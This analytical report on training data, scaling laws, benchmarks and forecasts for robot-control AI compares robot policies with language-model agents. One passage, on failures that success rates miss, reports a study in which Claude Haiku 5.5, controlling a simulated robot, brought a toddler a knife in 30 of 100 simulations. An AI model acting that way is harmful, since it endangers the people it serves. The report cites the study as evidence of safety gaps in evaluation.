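Generalist trained the base model of GEN-1 on recordings of people working while wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data. Each new task then needed about an hour of recordings from the robot itself. Average success on a handful of tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, was 19% for a network trained from scratch, 64% for the earlier GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearer evidence that recorded human work helps, because those two networks differed only in whether they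 were pretrained on it. GEN-1 also added reinforcement learning and other new methods, so more data doesn't fully explain the rise to 99%.

First-person video needs even less equipment, but it leaves out more information. O'Shei points out that video of a hand shows the intention behind a movement but not the joint torques, the sense of touch or the motor limits of any particular robot. Nvidia added hand and head tracking to its videos so that software could at least translate the hand's path into robot motion.

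Goldberg doubted that anyone would soon extract precise 3D motion from ordinary internet video. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since done it well enough to be useful. About four-fifths of its 50,000 hours of data are first-person internet clips, with hand positions estimated by software. The team first discarded more than half of the internet footage, including clips where the hands left the picture or the estimated positions jumped.

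Their experiments also show that the motion labels help. They trained two versions of a model on the same 1,000 hours of video. One predicted only future images, and the other also predicted hand motion for about half of the footage. Both then learned a set of simulated tasks from the same robot demonstrations. When the background changed, the video-only version succeeded about 13% of the time, however long it had trained on the video, while the version with motion labels rose to 40%.

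Extra video can fail to help when its labels are poor. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) measured success on three real-robot tasks, with 20 attempts at each, after training on increasing amounts of human video and a fixed set of robot data.

| Labels on the human video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated hand positions | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| Codes that a network learned for itself | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

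The fall at 5,000 hours came mostly from a cup task, where success dropped from 100% to 40%. That drop is too large to be luck over 20 attempts, although it could be specific to one training run. The learned codes describe what changed between one image and the next without locating each hand, which may make them less sensitive to tracking errors.

Small amounts of human video can make a robot policy worse. *UniWAM* (2026) mixed equal hours of robot and human recordings and found that the human half hurt the policy until the total reached about 1,000 hours, then helped more as the total grew. Human hands and robot grippers look and move differently, and a model seems to need a lot of data from both before it can learn what they have in common.

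### Simulation, predicted video and robots at work

Simulators give perfect labels at almost no cost, and they work well for robots that fly or walk. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with the object's microscopic surface. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation can still cover events that nobody wants to record, such as work inside a nuclear plant. Coding agents may also make simulators cheaper to build, but that would not solve the problem of handling objects if the friction errors remained.

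Generalist AI partly avoided the problem by putting simulated demonstrations into GEN-1.5's short-term memory. The real robot could then do some of the company's short tasks, even though the model had never trained on simulated data. The demonstration only has to show what to do, because the model already learned about contact from real recordings.

World action models draw instead on ordinary video, from which a video generator has learned how scenes change. *HumanScale* tested how much that knowledge helps by itself. A plain video generator trained on robot demonstrations of three tasks succeeded in 40% of attempts with familiar objects and none with new ones. Training the same generator on first-person human video before the robot demonstrations raised those rates to 92.5% and 90%. Knowledge of how scenes change apparently helped little without examples of people handling objects.

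Robots at work supply data on real contact, friction and mistakes, which every other source lacks. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is about twenty times as much data as the largest teleoperated set Goldberg cited, but all of it concerns parcels. Goldberg's plan is to use conventional engineering to get robots good enough to sell, let them collect data while they earn money, and extend them to neighbouring jobs, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. The difficulty is getting started, because nobody yet has the general-purpose robots that would collect the most varied data.

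### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model improves as its data, size or computing budget grows. Language-model developers use such formulas to decide whether a larger model is worth its price. Researchers had already found one for how well a robot policy copes with new places and objects as its training includes more of them, according to *The Curse of Precision* (2026). In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presented one for prediction error, from a dataset of 270,000 hours:

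error = (Dc ÷ D)^α.

Here D is the amount of data used in the first stage of training, and Dc and α are constants fitted for each kind of task. The error is the gap between the movement the model predicts and the one in a recording not used in training. Each doubling of D cuts the error by the same proportion, which would be about 7% if α were 0.1.

A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish the job, so Generalist also tested robots with judges who didn't know which model was in control. More data in the first stage led to higher success in these tests too, but all the models had already been trained on their tasks, with at least 5.6 hours of recordings. For a task the models had never been trained on, Generalist reported only the prediction error. The error kept falling for models with six or seven billion parameters but stopped falling early for one with a billion.

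*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compared models of two, five and ten billion parameters and found that model size mattered much less than dataset size, which went up to 20,000 hours. Both results make sense if a few billion parameters are enough for the existing data. In that case, robot companies would gain more from new recordings than from bigger networks, at least for now.

The curves look different for familiar and unfamiliar work. The table uses the two studies by Ma and colleagues. The studies' error figures can be compared only within a column.

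| What grew | Familiar tasks or scenes | Unfamiliar ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot recordings, up to 5,000 hours | Error fell steadily, to 0.0071 | Error stayed near 0.025 |
| Human video, 100 to 5,000 hours | Error fell from 0.0080 to 0.0067 | Error fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204 on new tasks |
| Human video, 100 to 50,000 hours | Success stayed at 87–89% | Success rose from 49% to 73% with new backgrounds |
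| The same | The same | Success rose from 21% to 43% with background, lighting, clutter and table height all changed |
| 45,900 hours of human video added to 14,600 hours of robot data | Not tested | Success rose from 20.0% to 30.5% on 20 real tasks without further training |

The most worrying result for companies that rely on teleoperation is that more robot data stopped helping with new tasks in *HumanScale*, which kept the tasks used for the first stage of training, for practice and for testing strictly separate. *HumanScale* attributes this to the sameness of laboratory recordings. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), by contrast, found that success rose steadily as robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, on 25 tasks and three kinds of robot. The real-robot trial in *HumanScale* compared human video only against using no extra data, so it doesn't confirm that human video beats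 robot recordings outside the prediction test.

Human video kept helping, but slowly. In *Open-HumanWAM*, success in changed scenes followed

success = a + b × log10(hours),

so each tenfold increase in data added a fixed number of points, 8 or 9 in the larger experiment. If the line continued, a robot would reach 90% with new backgrounds after about four million hours, less than half of what OpenAI has reportedly bought. With everything changed at once, it would need more than 40 billion hours, or about five million years of recording. No one should take the second figure as a forecast. A later version of the model, which learned from robot recordings as well as human video, already reached 84.6% on that kind of test. A change of recipe can be worth more than several tenfold increases in hours.

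Variety in the training data also matters more than total recording time. Ma and colleagues compared datasets that added new tasks and places as they grew with datasets that only added recordings of the same ones. Policies trained on the first kind improved faster, especially when scenes changed. According to *The Curse of Precision*, however, scaling for breadth is largely separate from scaling for precision, and a policy that handles many new objects can still be limited by the accuracy of its recordings.

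An independent test is the strongest check on all these curves. After 50,000 hours of human video and further training on robot data, the *Open-HumanWAM* model scored 14.2% on RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5% in September with no training for the benchmark. Skild AI's model, given written instructions, completed only 9% of steps on new tasks after 100,000 hours of data. More data does improve robot models, but no published curve yet shows one reaching high success on new tasks through more data alone.

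### Does dexterity need touch?

Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist who helped create the Roomba, thinks most of these companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he examines the successes they want to repeat in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He argues that engineers first prepared the data for these systems with methods that drew on human hearing, sight and writing, though people describe the systems as having learned everything from raw data. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has done the same for touch, and there is no standard way to record, transmit or replay it.

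Brooks argues that touch matters because human hands depend on it. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that no amount of video of hands can contain what a robot needs to learn, and he expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial stake in this too.

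The match video also supports a weaker conclusion than his, because the woman did light the match, though slowly, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand.

The best evidence against Brooks's view comes from challenges set by his colleague Benjie Holson, who had made the same complaints about missing force and touch. Holson published 15 household challenges in September 2025 and expected them to take up to a year and a half. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including using a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter on bread. Holson had thought those two would need force sensing, but the robots had no force sensors. A camera near the fingers showed the rubber tips bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the policy learned to judge force from those images. Holson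 now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of fifteen.

He still holds part of the argument. The demonstrations might fail with a different table, different light or another sock, and he estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, which is close to the *Open-HumanWAM* curve. Touch also helps where it's available, as it did when Zhou and colleagues gave Astra measured forces. The evidence favours a narrower version of Brooks's claim. Cameras can replace touch for many jobs if a robot has enough examples of each one, but touch would probably reduce the number it needs.

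His complaint that nobody collects the data is also becoming less true. 虎嗅's round table mentions a touch dataset of about 3,000 hours, roughly 0.3% of the size of Human-1M, and attributes the shortage to sensors rather than models. If touch turns out to be essential, robotics is about where it was with ordinary robot recordings a few years ago, and general-purpose models have no existing store of touch data to draw on either.

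### Where Astra's skill came from

Astra's progress is odd given how much robot data others have collected. OpenAI has published no robot dataset for it, yet it overtook policies trained on thousands of hours of robot data. One explanation is transfer, since a model that has learned geometry, 3D modelling, code and how to correct its own mistakes may need only a way to send commands to a robot arm. The other is that OpenAI trained Astra on robot data without disclosing it.

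Transfer from other data explains what happened in September fairly well. Playground compared 21 language models' ratings in its Robot Intelligence Index with their results on 13 coding benchmarks, and the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be perfect agreement). One would expect this if models control robots mainly by reasoning and writing code. Astra's weakness with joint angles in the *Embo-Harness* tests also fits this explanation, since robot recordings usually contain joint angles.

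The November results are harder to explain. Playground fitted a line to the 13 models released before October, including GPT-6 Astra, and measured how far above it later models were.

| Model | Points above the rating that its coding skill predicts |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (rated on one robot benchmark only) | 237 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Close to the line |

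On this index, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are about nine times what its coding scores suggest. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70. When Playground added a general intelligence index to the calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above its predicted rating.

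Playground believes that the labs are fine-tuning their models for robots, but says its public results can't establish the cause. Robot training is only one possible explanation for the performance that coding and general intelligence don't account for. Better vision could also be the cause, since coding benchmarks barely test whether a model can tell how far away a cup is. So could practice at operating computers by sight, or more persistence over hundreds of turns. Percentiles also bunch together near the top, so a strong new model can improve a great deal but move up only a few places, which makes a straight line underestimate its performance. The trend is also based on 13 models, and the newest are near or beyond the edge of its range.

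Google has been training robot models for years and still released a general model close to the line. Either Google kept its robot data for the separate Gemini Robotics models, or the data helps a general model less than Playground suspects.

OpenAI's reported data purchases and its collection laboratory fit the second explanation. But the purchases don't show that any particular model was trained on the data, which OpenAI may have meant for a later one. Outsiders could test this without OpenAI's help. They could repeat the joint-angle experiment with GPT-6.2 Astra, because a model trained on robot recordings should have improved most at the kind of command those recordings contain. They could also simulate a robot with an unusual gripper and number of joints, where training on common arms would help less but general reasoning should carry over almost intact.

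### What each explanation implies

If most robot skill came from other kinds of data, the data gap would matter mainly to companies that train robot models, and general models could absorb specialised policies at the pace of general AI progress. Any developer with a strong enough model would get robot skill as a by-product, without owning a robot. Michael's warning would apply in full, since curves based on hours of robot data would miss the main source of improvement. Transfer is weakest for tasks that depend on contact, because nothing written on the internet records how a plug feels as it slides in. General models might therefore still leave the last few millimetres to specialised policies.

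If OpenAI trained Astra on robots, absorption is still possible under the product rule, but it depends on spending. General-purpose developers would face the same slow scaling curves as Generalist and Xiaomi, with perhaps twenty times as much data and a far better model to start from. This could be somewhat reassuring for robot companies, because the same recordings should improve their own models too. A startup that can't match the purchases would need data that money can't quickly buy, most obviously from robots already working for customers. This favours firms with large fleets, such as Amazon, but it favours robot-model generalisation only if skills learned on one job transfer to the next.

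I think it would probably be wrong to rule out a mixture of the two. General training may have prepared Astra to learn unusually well from a little robot practice. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task after training on half a million hours of human work. If a general-purpose model needs similarly little, developers could add robot skill to each release cheaply, and a large data archive would no longer protect a company much from competitors.

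## Extrapolating robot benchmark trends

The Robot Intelligence Index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra rated far above what its coding scores predict, combines each policy's results on many benchmarks into one rating. This lets forecasters fit a single trend line to the whole field and extend it. Playground did this in November 2026, and its forecast for the coming year depends heavily on which months of data it uses.

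### From scores to ratings

The ratings work much like those of chess players. Playground compares policies on the benchmarks they share, and the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one policy will outscore the other:

odds that A outscores B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400).

A policy with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of outscoring the other. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1250, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 2051. The 801-point gap gives odds of 10^(801/400), or about 100 to 1. (Playground's figure is 104 to 1, presumably from unrounded ratings.) The odds of Claude Fable 5.2 outscoring π0 are about 50 to 1, so GPT-6.2 Astra should outscore Claude Fable 5.2 roughly two times in three.

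These ratings can rank policies that were never tested on the same benchmark. If the odds are 3 to 1 that A outscores B and 4 to 1 that B outscores C, the formula gives odds of 12 to 1 that A outscores C. This assumes that robot skill is a single quantity, which is only partly true. On RoboColiseum, for example, language models led at following instructions but trailed a specialised policy at pouring and opening doors. A policy's rating therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks in the index. The assumption matters most for large gaps, which are hard to measure directly. At odds of 100 to 1 against it, π0 would win only about once in a hundred comparisons.

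Uneven coverage can also make ratings less reliable. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems on records of people comparing chatbots. Glicko, a system from e-sports, ranked models most consistently when some had many more comparisons than others. The common Bradley-Terry method was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Coverage of robot models is very uneven, and GPT-6.2 Sol's rating comes from a single robot benchmark.

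*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) rates policies from head-to-head contests on real arms, which volunteers run without knowing which policy is which. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index of general AI ability that uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, to estimate both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model. This helps with forecasting because ability and difficulty together give an expected score, whereas the Robot Intelligence Index gives only the odds of beating a rival.

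### Five months or five weeks

Over two years, the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. Over a year, the slower pace would multiply the odds by about 5 and the faster pace by about 1,350.

Playground applied both paces of improvement to the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, the real-robot version of RoboDojo, where the best language model now finishes one in ten. At the faster pace, the best model would finish about nine in ten within a year, and each finished task would take about 3 minutes and cost about $12 in tokens. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter, and each finished task would take roughly 12 minutes and cost roughly $46.

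All of these savings come from fewer failures, so the estimates may understate the time saved. 量子位 reports that in XDOF's real-robot tests, the average delay before each new batch of movements fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Winning is different from succeeding

Suppose one policy finishes 12% of the tasks on every benchmark and another finishes 10%. The first outscores the second every time, so its rating ends up much higher, although both policies fail at least 88% of the tasks.

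A new test called Robots' Last Exam opened to the public at the end of November, with ten scenes from real workplaces and tasks such as making milk tea and running a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two highest-rated policies in the index, both scored zero on manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). π0 would presumably score zero as well. If all the policies score zero, the result gives no reason to change their ratings.

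Playground's projections allow for the difference. A policy that finishes one task in ten has odds of success of 1 to 9. If those odds grew 1,350-fold in a year, it would finish more than 99% of the tasks, whereas Playground projects about 90%. Both of its projections fit a gentler rule:

growth in odds of success ≈ (growth in odds of outscoring π0)^0.6.

XDOF's results allow a rough check of the 0.6 exponent. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 317 points above GPT-6 Astra on the index, which corresponds to 6.2 times better odds. An exponent of 0.6 implies that its odds of success on robot tasks should be 6.2^0.6 = 3.0 times as high. On XDOF's 16 tasks, the success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2%, which makes the odds 2.9 times as high. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models on one benchmark, and the exponent could easily be different for pouring or for walking robots.

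### Two releases in eight days

The five-week pace is based on very few observations. Since the start of September, six models have held the lead in the index. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it eight days later. Together they raised the top rating by 281 points, nearly a year of progress at the five-month pace.

The ratings imply that the top rating had risen only 36 points before that, between GPT-6 Astra's release on September 3 and the week before Fable 5.2, although the leading model changed three times. A line fitted to those nine weeks would have shown the odds doubling about every seven months, and a forecaster might have concluded that progress was slowing down.

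Progress could also be slower than the five-month doubling pace. Playground's fit covers the whole two years, including the recent jump, but between August 2025 and August 2026 the odds grew only 2.4-fold, doubling about every nine and a half months.

There is still a good argument that the recent change is real. The trend line tracks only the top score, so it misses progress further down the ranking. During the index's slow year, language models were improving quickly at controlling robots. On Anthropic's suite of simulated robot tests, the composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026. The line may have turned upwards because language models overtook the robot policies. In that case, the language models' rate of improvement is the one to extrapolate.

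General AI models have had a similar speed-up, and it lasted. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. That is a speed-up of 2.3 times, whereas Playground's two rates of progress differ by a factor of more than four.

The table adds two cases to Playground's. One assumes that the slow pace of the year before August 2026 continues, and the other assumes that the five-month pace speeds up by the same factor of 2.3. The last column uses the 0.6 rule for both.

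| Assumed pace | Odds double every | Leader's odds against π0, November 2027 | Hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the year to August 2026 | 9.5 months | 250 to 1 | About one in six |
| Playground's two-year fit | 5 months | 550 to 1 | About a quarter |
| Sped up like reasoning models | 9 weeks | 5,000 to 1 | About half |
| Playground's fit since September | 5 weeks | 140,000 to 1 | About nine in ten |

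The "about half" row relies on a loose analogy between two different indexes, but it seems a better central guess than either of Playground's projections. The recent jump was too large to ignore, but two releases aren't enough to establish a new pace.

### Benchmarks fill up

Even a real trend becomes hard to follow as robots improve, because scores approach the maximum the tests allow. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Artificial Analysis previewed its test for real robot arms in October. By November the leading models were within a few points of one another near the top of the scale, and the firm released the harder humanoid test on November 25. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem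 across AI, with progress outpacing the tests built to measure it.

When two policies both finish nearly every task, chance determines which one scores higher. The index could then level off even as robots keep improving. Evaluators can switch to harder benchmarks, but they have little reason to run a 2024 policy like π0 on them, so each switch makes the comparison with π0 less direct. A fixed set of tasks, like Playground's five benchmarks, keeps the comparison direct until policies can finish nearly all of them.

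A robot policy can score near the maximum on a benchmark and still be unreliable. π0.5 failed most of the altered LIBERO tasks that CaP-Agent0 also attempted, but *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* reports that it scores over 90% on the standard ones. OpenVLA, an older VLA, also scores over 90% on the standard tasks but zero on the altered ones. According to NVIDIA, one reason robot benchmarks can overstate a policy's ability is that the training and test scenes nearly always come from the same visual source.

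Testing also takes more attempts as policies improve. Paxton (2026), a roboticist who writes about evaluation, quotes Jason Ma of Dyna Robotics as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a clear signal takes so long to get once models do fairly well. The standard sample-size formula gives about 80 attempts per policy to distinguish success rates of 20% and 40%, about 430 for 90% and 95%, and about 4,700 for 99% and 99.5%. XDOF's six robot stations complete 480 attempts a day, so the last comparison would occupy them for almost three weeks. Warehouse customers care most about this range, but few evaluators can run enough attempts to measure it.

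The effort of testing also influences which tasks get into a benchmark. Paxton's It Can Think post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that RoboLab and RoboArena consist largely of picking things up and putting them down. Robots that move around take far longer to test. About 60 teams entered a home-robot competition that Paxton helped run at Meta, but the organisers could test only three entries in a real apartment, and only briefly. Trends across such benchmarks therefore mainly reflect performance on tabletop tasks.

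### Who runs the tests

Playground and the startup RoboCurve both invite developers to submit models for evaluation, and XDOF supplies robot infrastructure. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes RoboCurve as a public benefit corporation with open-source tools. A steep curve is good publicity for all three companies, which also choose the tasks, the starting date of a fit and the headline. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, and Playground published the slow projection beside the fast one.

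Volunteers can distort results too. Paxton recounts that some teams that signed up to evaluate policies for RoboArena often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. If a team drops comparisons that are going badly for its own policy, that policy's rating rises. RoboArena now marks policies with few results.

Open records would make such problems easier to catch, because outsiders could check a rating against recordings of the tests. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) describes the plans for RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face. The project offers more than 100 real robots in 140 environments, and the partners plan to provide 10,000 hours of testing and publish every attempt, including failures.

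The recordings might also help separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it, since a rating combines the two. In RoboColiseum experiments described by 新智元, removing the software's feedback on how far each movement had missed its target cut success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and lengthened the average attempt from 33 to 58 minutes. A policy can therefore climb the index through better software alone. That is progress for whoever uses the robot, but it's a poor basis for predicting what the next model will do.

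### The slower trend of robot models

Dedicated robot models are still improving at about the two-year pace, according to Playground. This can be checked against NVIDIA's RoboLab ranking, which reports success rates. The last column shows each policy's odds of success divided by π0's.

| Policy | Type | Success on RoboLab | Odds of success relative to π0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 1 |
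| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 7 |
| Lakeside | Robot model | 51.0% | 20 |
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 117 |

π0 came out in October 2024, and the ranking dates from about two years later. The robot models' best odds therefore doubled every five to six months, in line with Playground's slower pace. The best language-model agent, measured from the same starting point, took about three and a half months per doubling. AMP1 also had a depth camera, which Lakeside lacked. RoboLab may feed the index, in which case the agreement is not independent. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process, so this comparison can't be updated for now.

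If language models kept to the five-week pace and robot models to the five-month one, the gap between them would grow about 250-fold in a year, and general models would look almost certain to absorb robot control. But public rankings probably understate the robot models, since RoboDojo's leaves out the strongest systems from Google, Generalist and Skild AI. The choice of benchmark also matters. On RoboDojo-Agent, a ranking for agents, a system from the Chinese company Manifold AI scored 46.58 in October and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97, as 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reports.

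The rankings also change faster than they used to. In his blog post, written before the recent jump, Paxton was struck by how long older policies such as π0.5 stayed near the top, and concluded that anyone could still win. By late November, nine of the ten highest-rated policies in the index were less than three months old, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume one company will keep its lead.

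### What a trend line can forecast

Trend lines are most useful for forecasting test scores a few months ahead, and the time and cost per finished task that follow from those scores. The paces in the table will soon be easy to tell apart, because by mid-February 2027 the leader would be rated about 2,360 at the five-week pace and 2,120 at the five-month pace.

Reliability at work is much harder to forecast. Commercial warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds of success by 11. Under the 0.6 rule, the odds in the index would have to grow more than 50-fold to produce that rise, which would take about seven months at the fast pace and almost two and a half years at the slow one. Nobody has tested the rule in that range. In their review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain warn that most demonstrations show robots tuned to particular tasks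 and settings, so readers shouldn't assume transfer that hasn't been shown.

Some failures don't appear in success rates. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to provoke mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Given the same situations as text, the models nearly always behaved well. A benchmark that checks only whether the robot delivered the object would count those 30 deliveries as successes.

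Ratings also don't measure how many robots factories can build or how many customers will want them. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reported Stanford's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. That rate could fall steeply within a year even if no household bought a robot. Forecasts of adoption need separate evidence on production, prices, safety approval and how quickly owners replace working machines.

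## Comparable fields, past forecasts and questions that can be resolved

General-purpose models have taken over from most specialised language systems and much of mathematics AI, while chess, protein-structure prediction and weather forecasting still use specialised models. Because these five fields were chosen to include both outcomes, they can't show how common each outcome is. They are more useful for working out the conditions under which specialised models remain in use.

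### Language and mathematics

Language processing moved from specialised to general models in two steps. Around 2018, developers found that fine-tuning a pretrained model such as BERT worked better than training a new model for each task. A few years later, larger models could do most of the same tasks from an instruction alone, and many developers stopped fine-tuning. Rivière and Denain see early signs that robot manipulation is going through the first step.

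The second step was easy in language because text was abundant, the answer was also text, and a delay of a few seconds rarely mattered. None of these conditions holds for moving a robot arm, although broad knowledge does help a robot asked to tidy a kitchen. Small language systems are still used mainly for huge volumes of tiny jobs, such as spam filtering, and warehouse picking has similar economics.

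In mathematics, the switch from specialised to general systems took about a year. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. In 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it also set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index.

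Mathematics suited general models because a proof is just as good after an hour's thought, and software can check it. A coding agent writing a robot program in a simulator has the same advantages, but a model controlling a real arm as it pours a drink does not. It has to react as the liquid moves, and a person has to check the glass and clean up any spills.

### Chess, proteins and weather

Chess has exact rules, so a program can generate unlimited practice games without simulation error. Networks trained on these games are small enough for an engine such as Stockfish to examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. A general-purpose model can call the engine when it needs a strong move, so its developer has little reason to compete with specialised engines.

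Robot walking has much in common with chess. Simulators reproduce walking well, a single bad step can end the attempt, and the robot must correct its balance within milliseconds. Handling objects is different because simulators still model friction inaccurately.

For protein structure prediction, the deciding factor was a public archive of data. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had deposited there over about fifty years. It outputs precise coordinates for every atom, a task that ordinary text gives a model little practice in. Robot control also requires precise numbers, but robot makers have no comparable archive. Companies keep most recordings of robots private, and the recordings come from robots with different bodies.

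In weather forecasting, computing requirements and the amount of output also mattered. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, learned from about forty years of global records and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Each forecast contains millions of numbers, which a language model would be slow to write out one by one. Robot control has a smaller version of the same problem. Sending fifty commands a second to seven joints requires 350 numbers a second, or perhaps 800 tokens, which is about twenty times as fast as GPT-6 Astra writes.

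These comparisons suggest that general models will take over planning and program-writing in robotics, while small trained controllers will continue to handle balance. They leave open what will happen with robot arms that handle objects. The main obstacle there is a lack of data, which OpenAI has been buying. DeepMind built the specialised models AlphaFold and GraphCast, so a general-purpose developer could also end up owning the leading specialised robot model, which would still count as a robot model under the product rule.

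Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised forecasting systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these systems. The startups that make the specialised systems mostly build forecasting software around an AI model. Robotics companies whose main asset is the software around somebody else's language model may have a similarly short lead.

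### Holson's household tasks

Benjie Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, from September 2025, set 15 household challenges that were also a forecast of which obstacles mattered. Holson listed four things that robots trained by teleoperation lacked: force feedback at the wrists, fine finger control, a sense of touch, and precision better than 1 to 3 cm. He then chose tasks that seemed to need them, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events.

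He expected a robot to get through a door with a round knob by December and thought hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away. IHMC Robotics managed the door by mid-October, and on December 22 Physical Intelligence showed robots doing most of the other tasks. According to its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for each task, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings.

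Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He estimates that robots completed the tasks about 15 months sooner than he expected.

His forecast held up better on tasks limited by the robot's hand. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Nobody had claimed the one-handed version of the key task either. A better model alone would not have solved these problems.

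The challenge also required little reliability or speed. The first robot to succeed in one uncut video won the medal, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. Physical Intelligence's policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, which is enough for a video but not for a product. Holson was wrong about when demonstrations would arrive, but his error is weak evidence of when people will be able to buy such a robot.

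Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no prior robot training. That model succeeded at none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the π0.6-based model. The company concluded that large-scale robot pretraining was essential. That was a reasonable conclusion in December 2025, but GPT-6 Astra's later results make it doubtful as a general rule.

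Holson has since set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, and he admits he is less confident in his guesses. One task is to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away. The egg is in the air for about half a second, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about ten seconds to decide on each batch of movements in XDOF's tests. The model is therefore currently too slow to control the catch directly, but a small trained network or a program written in advance might manage it. Other tasks, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback, combine reading with finger control and might suit a hybrid system.

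Experts also underestimated progress in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median expert gave it a 60% chance. One year later, a proof made with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The panel was right to lean towards yes, but it had left a 40% chance that this would not happen by 2040.

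### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasts about products have usually erred in the opposite direction, by expecting them too soon. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames this on people confusing the speed of research with the speed of adoption. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Holson makes the same point, noting that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

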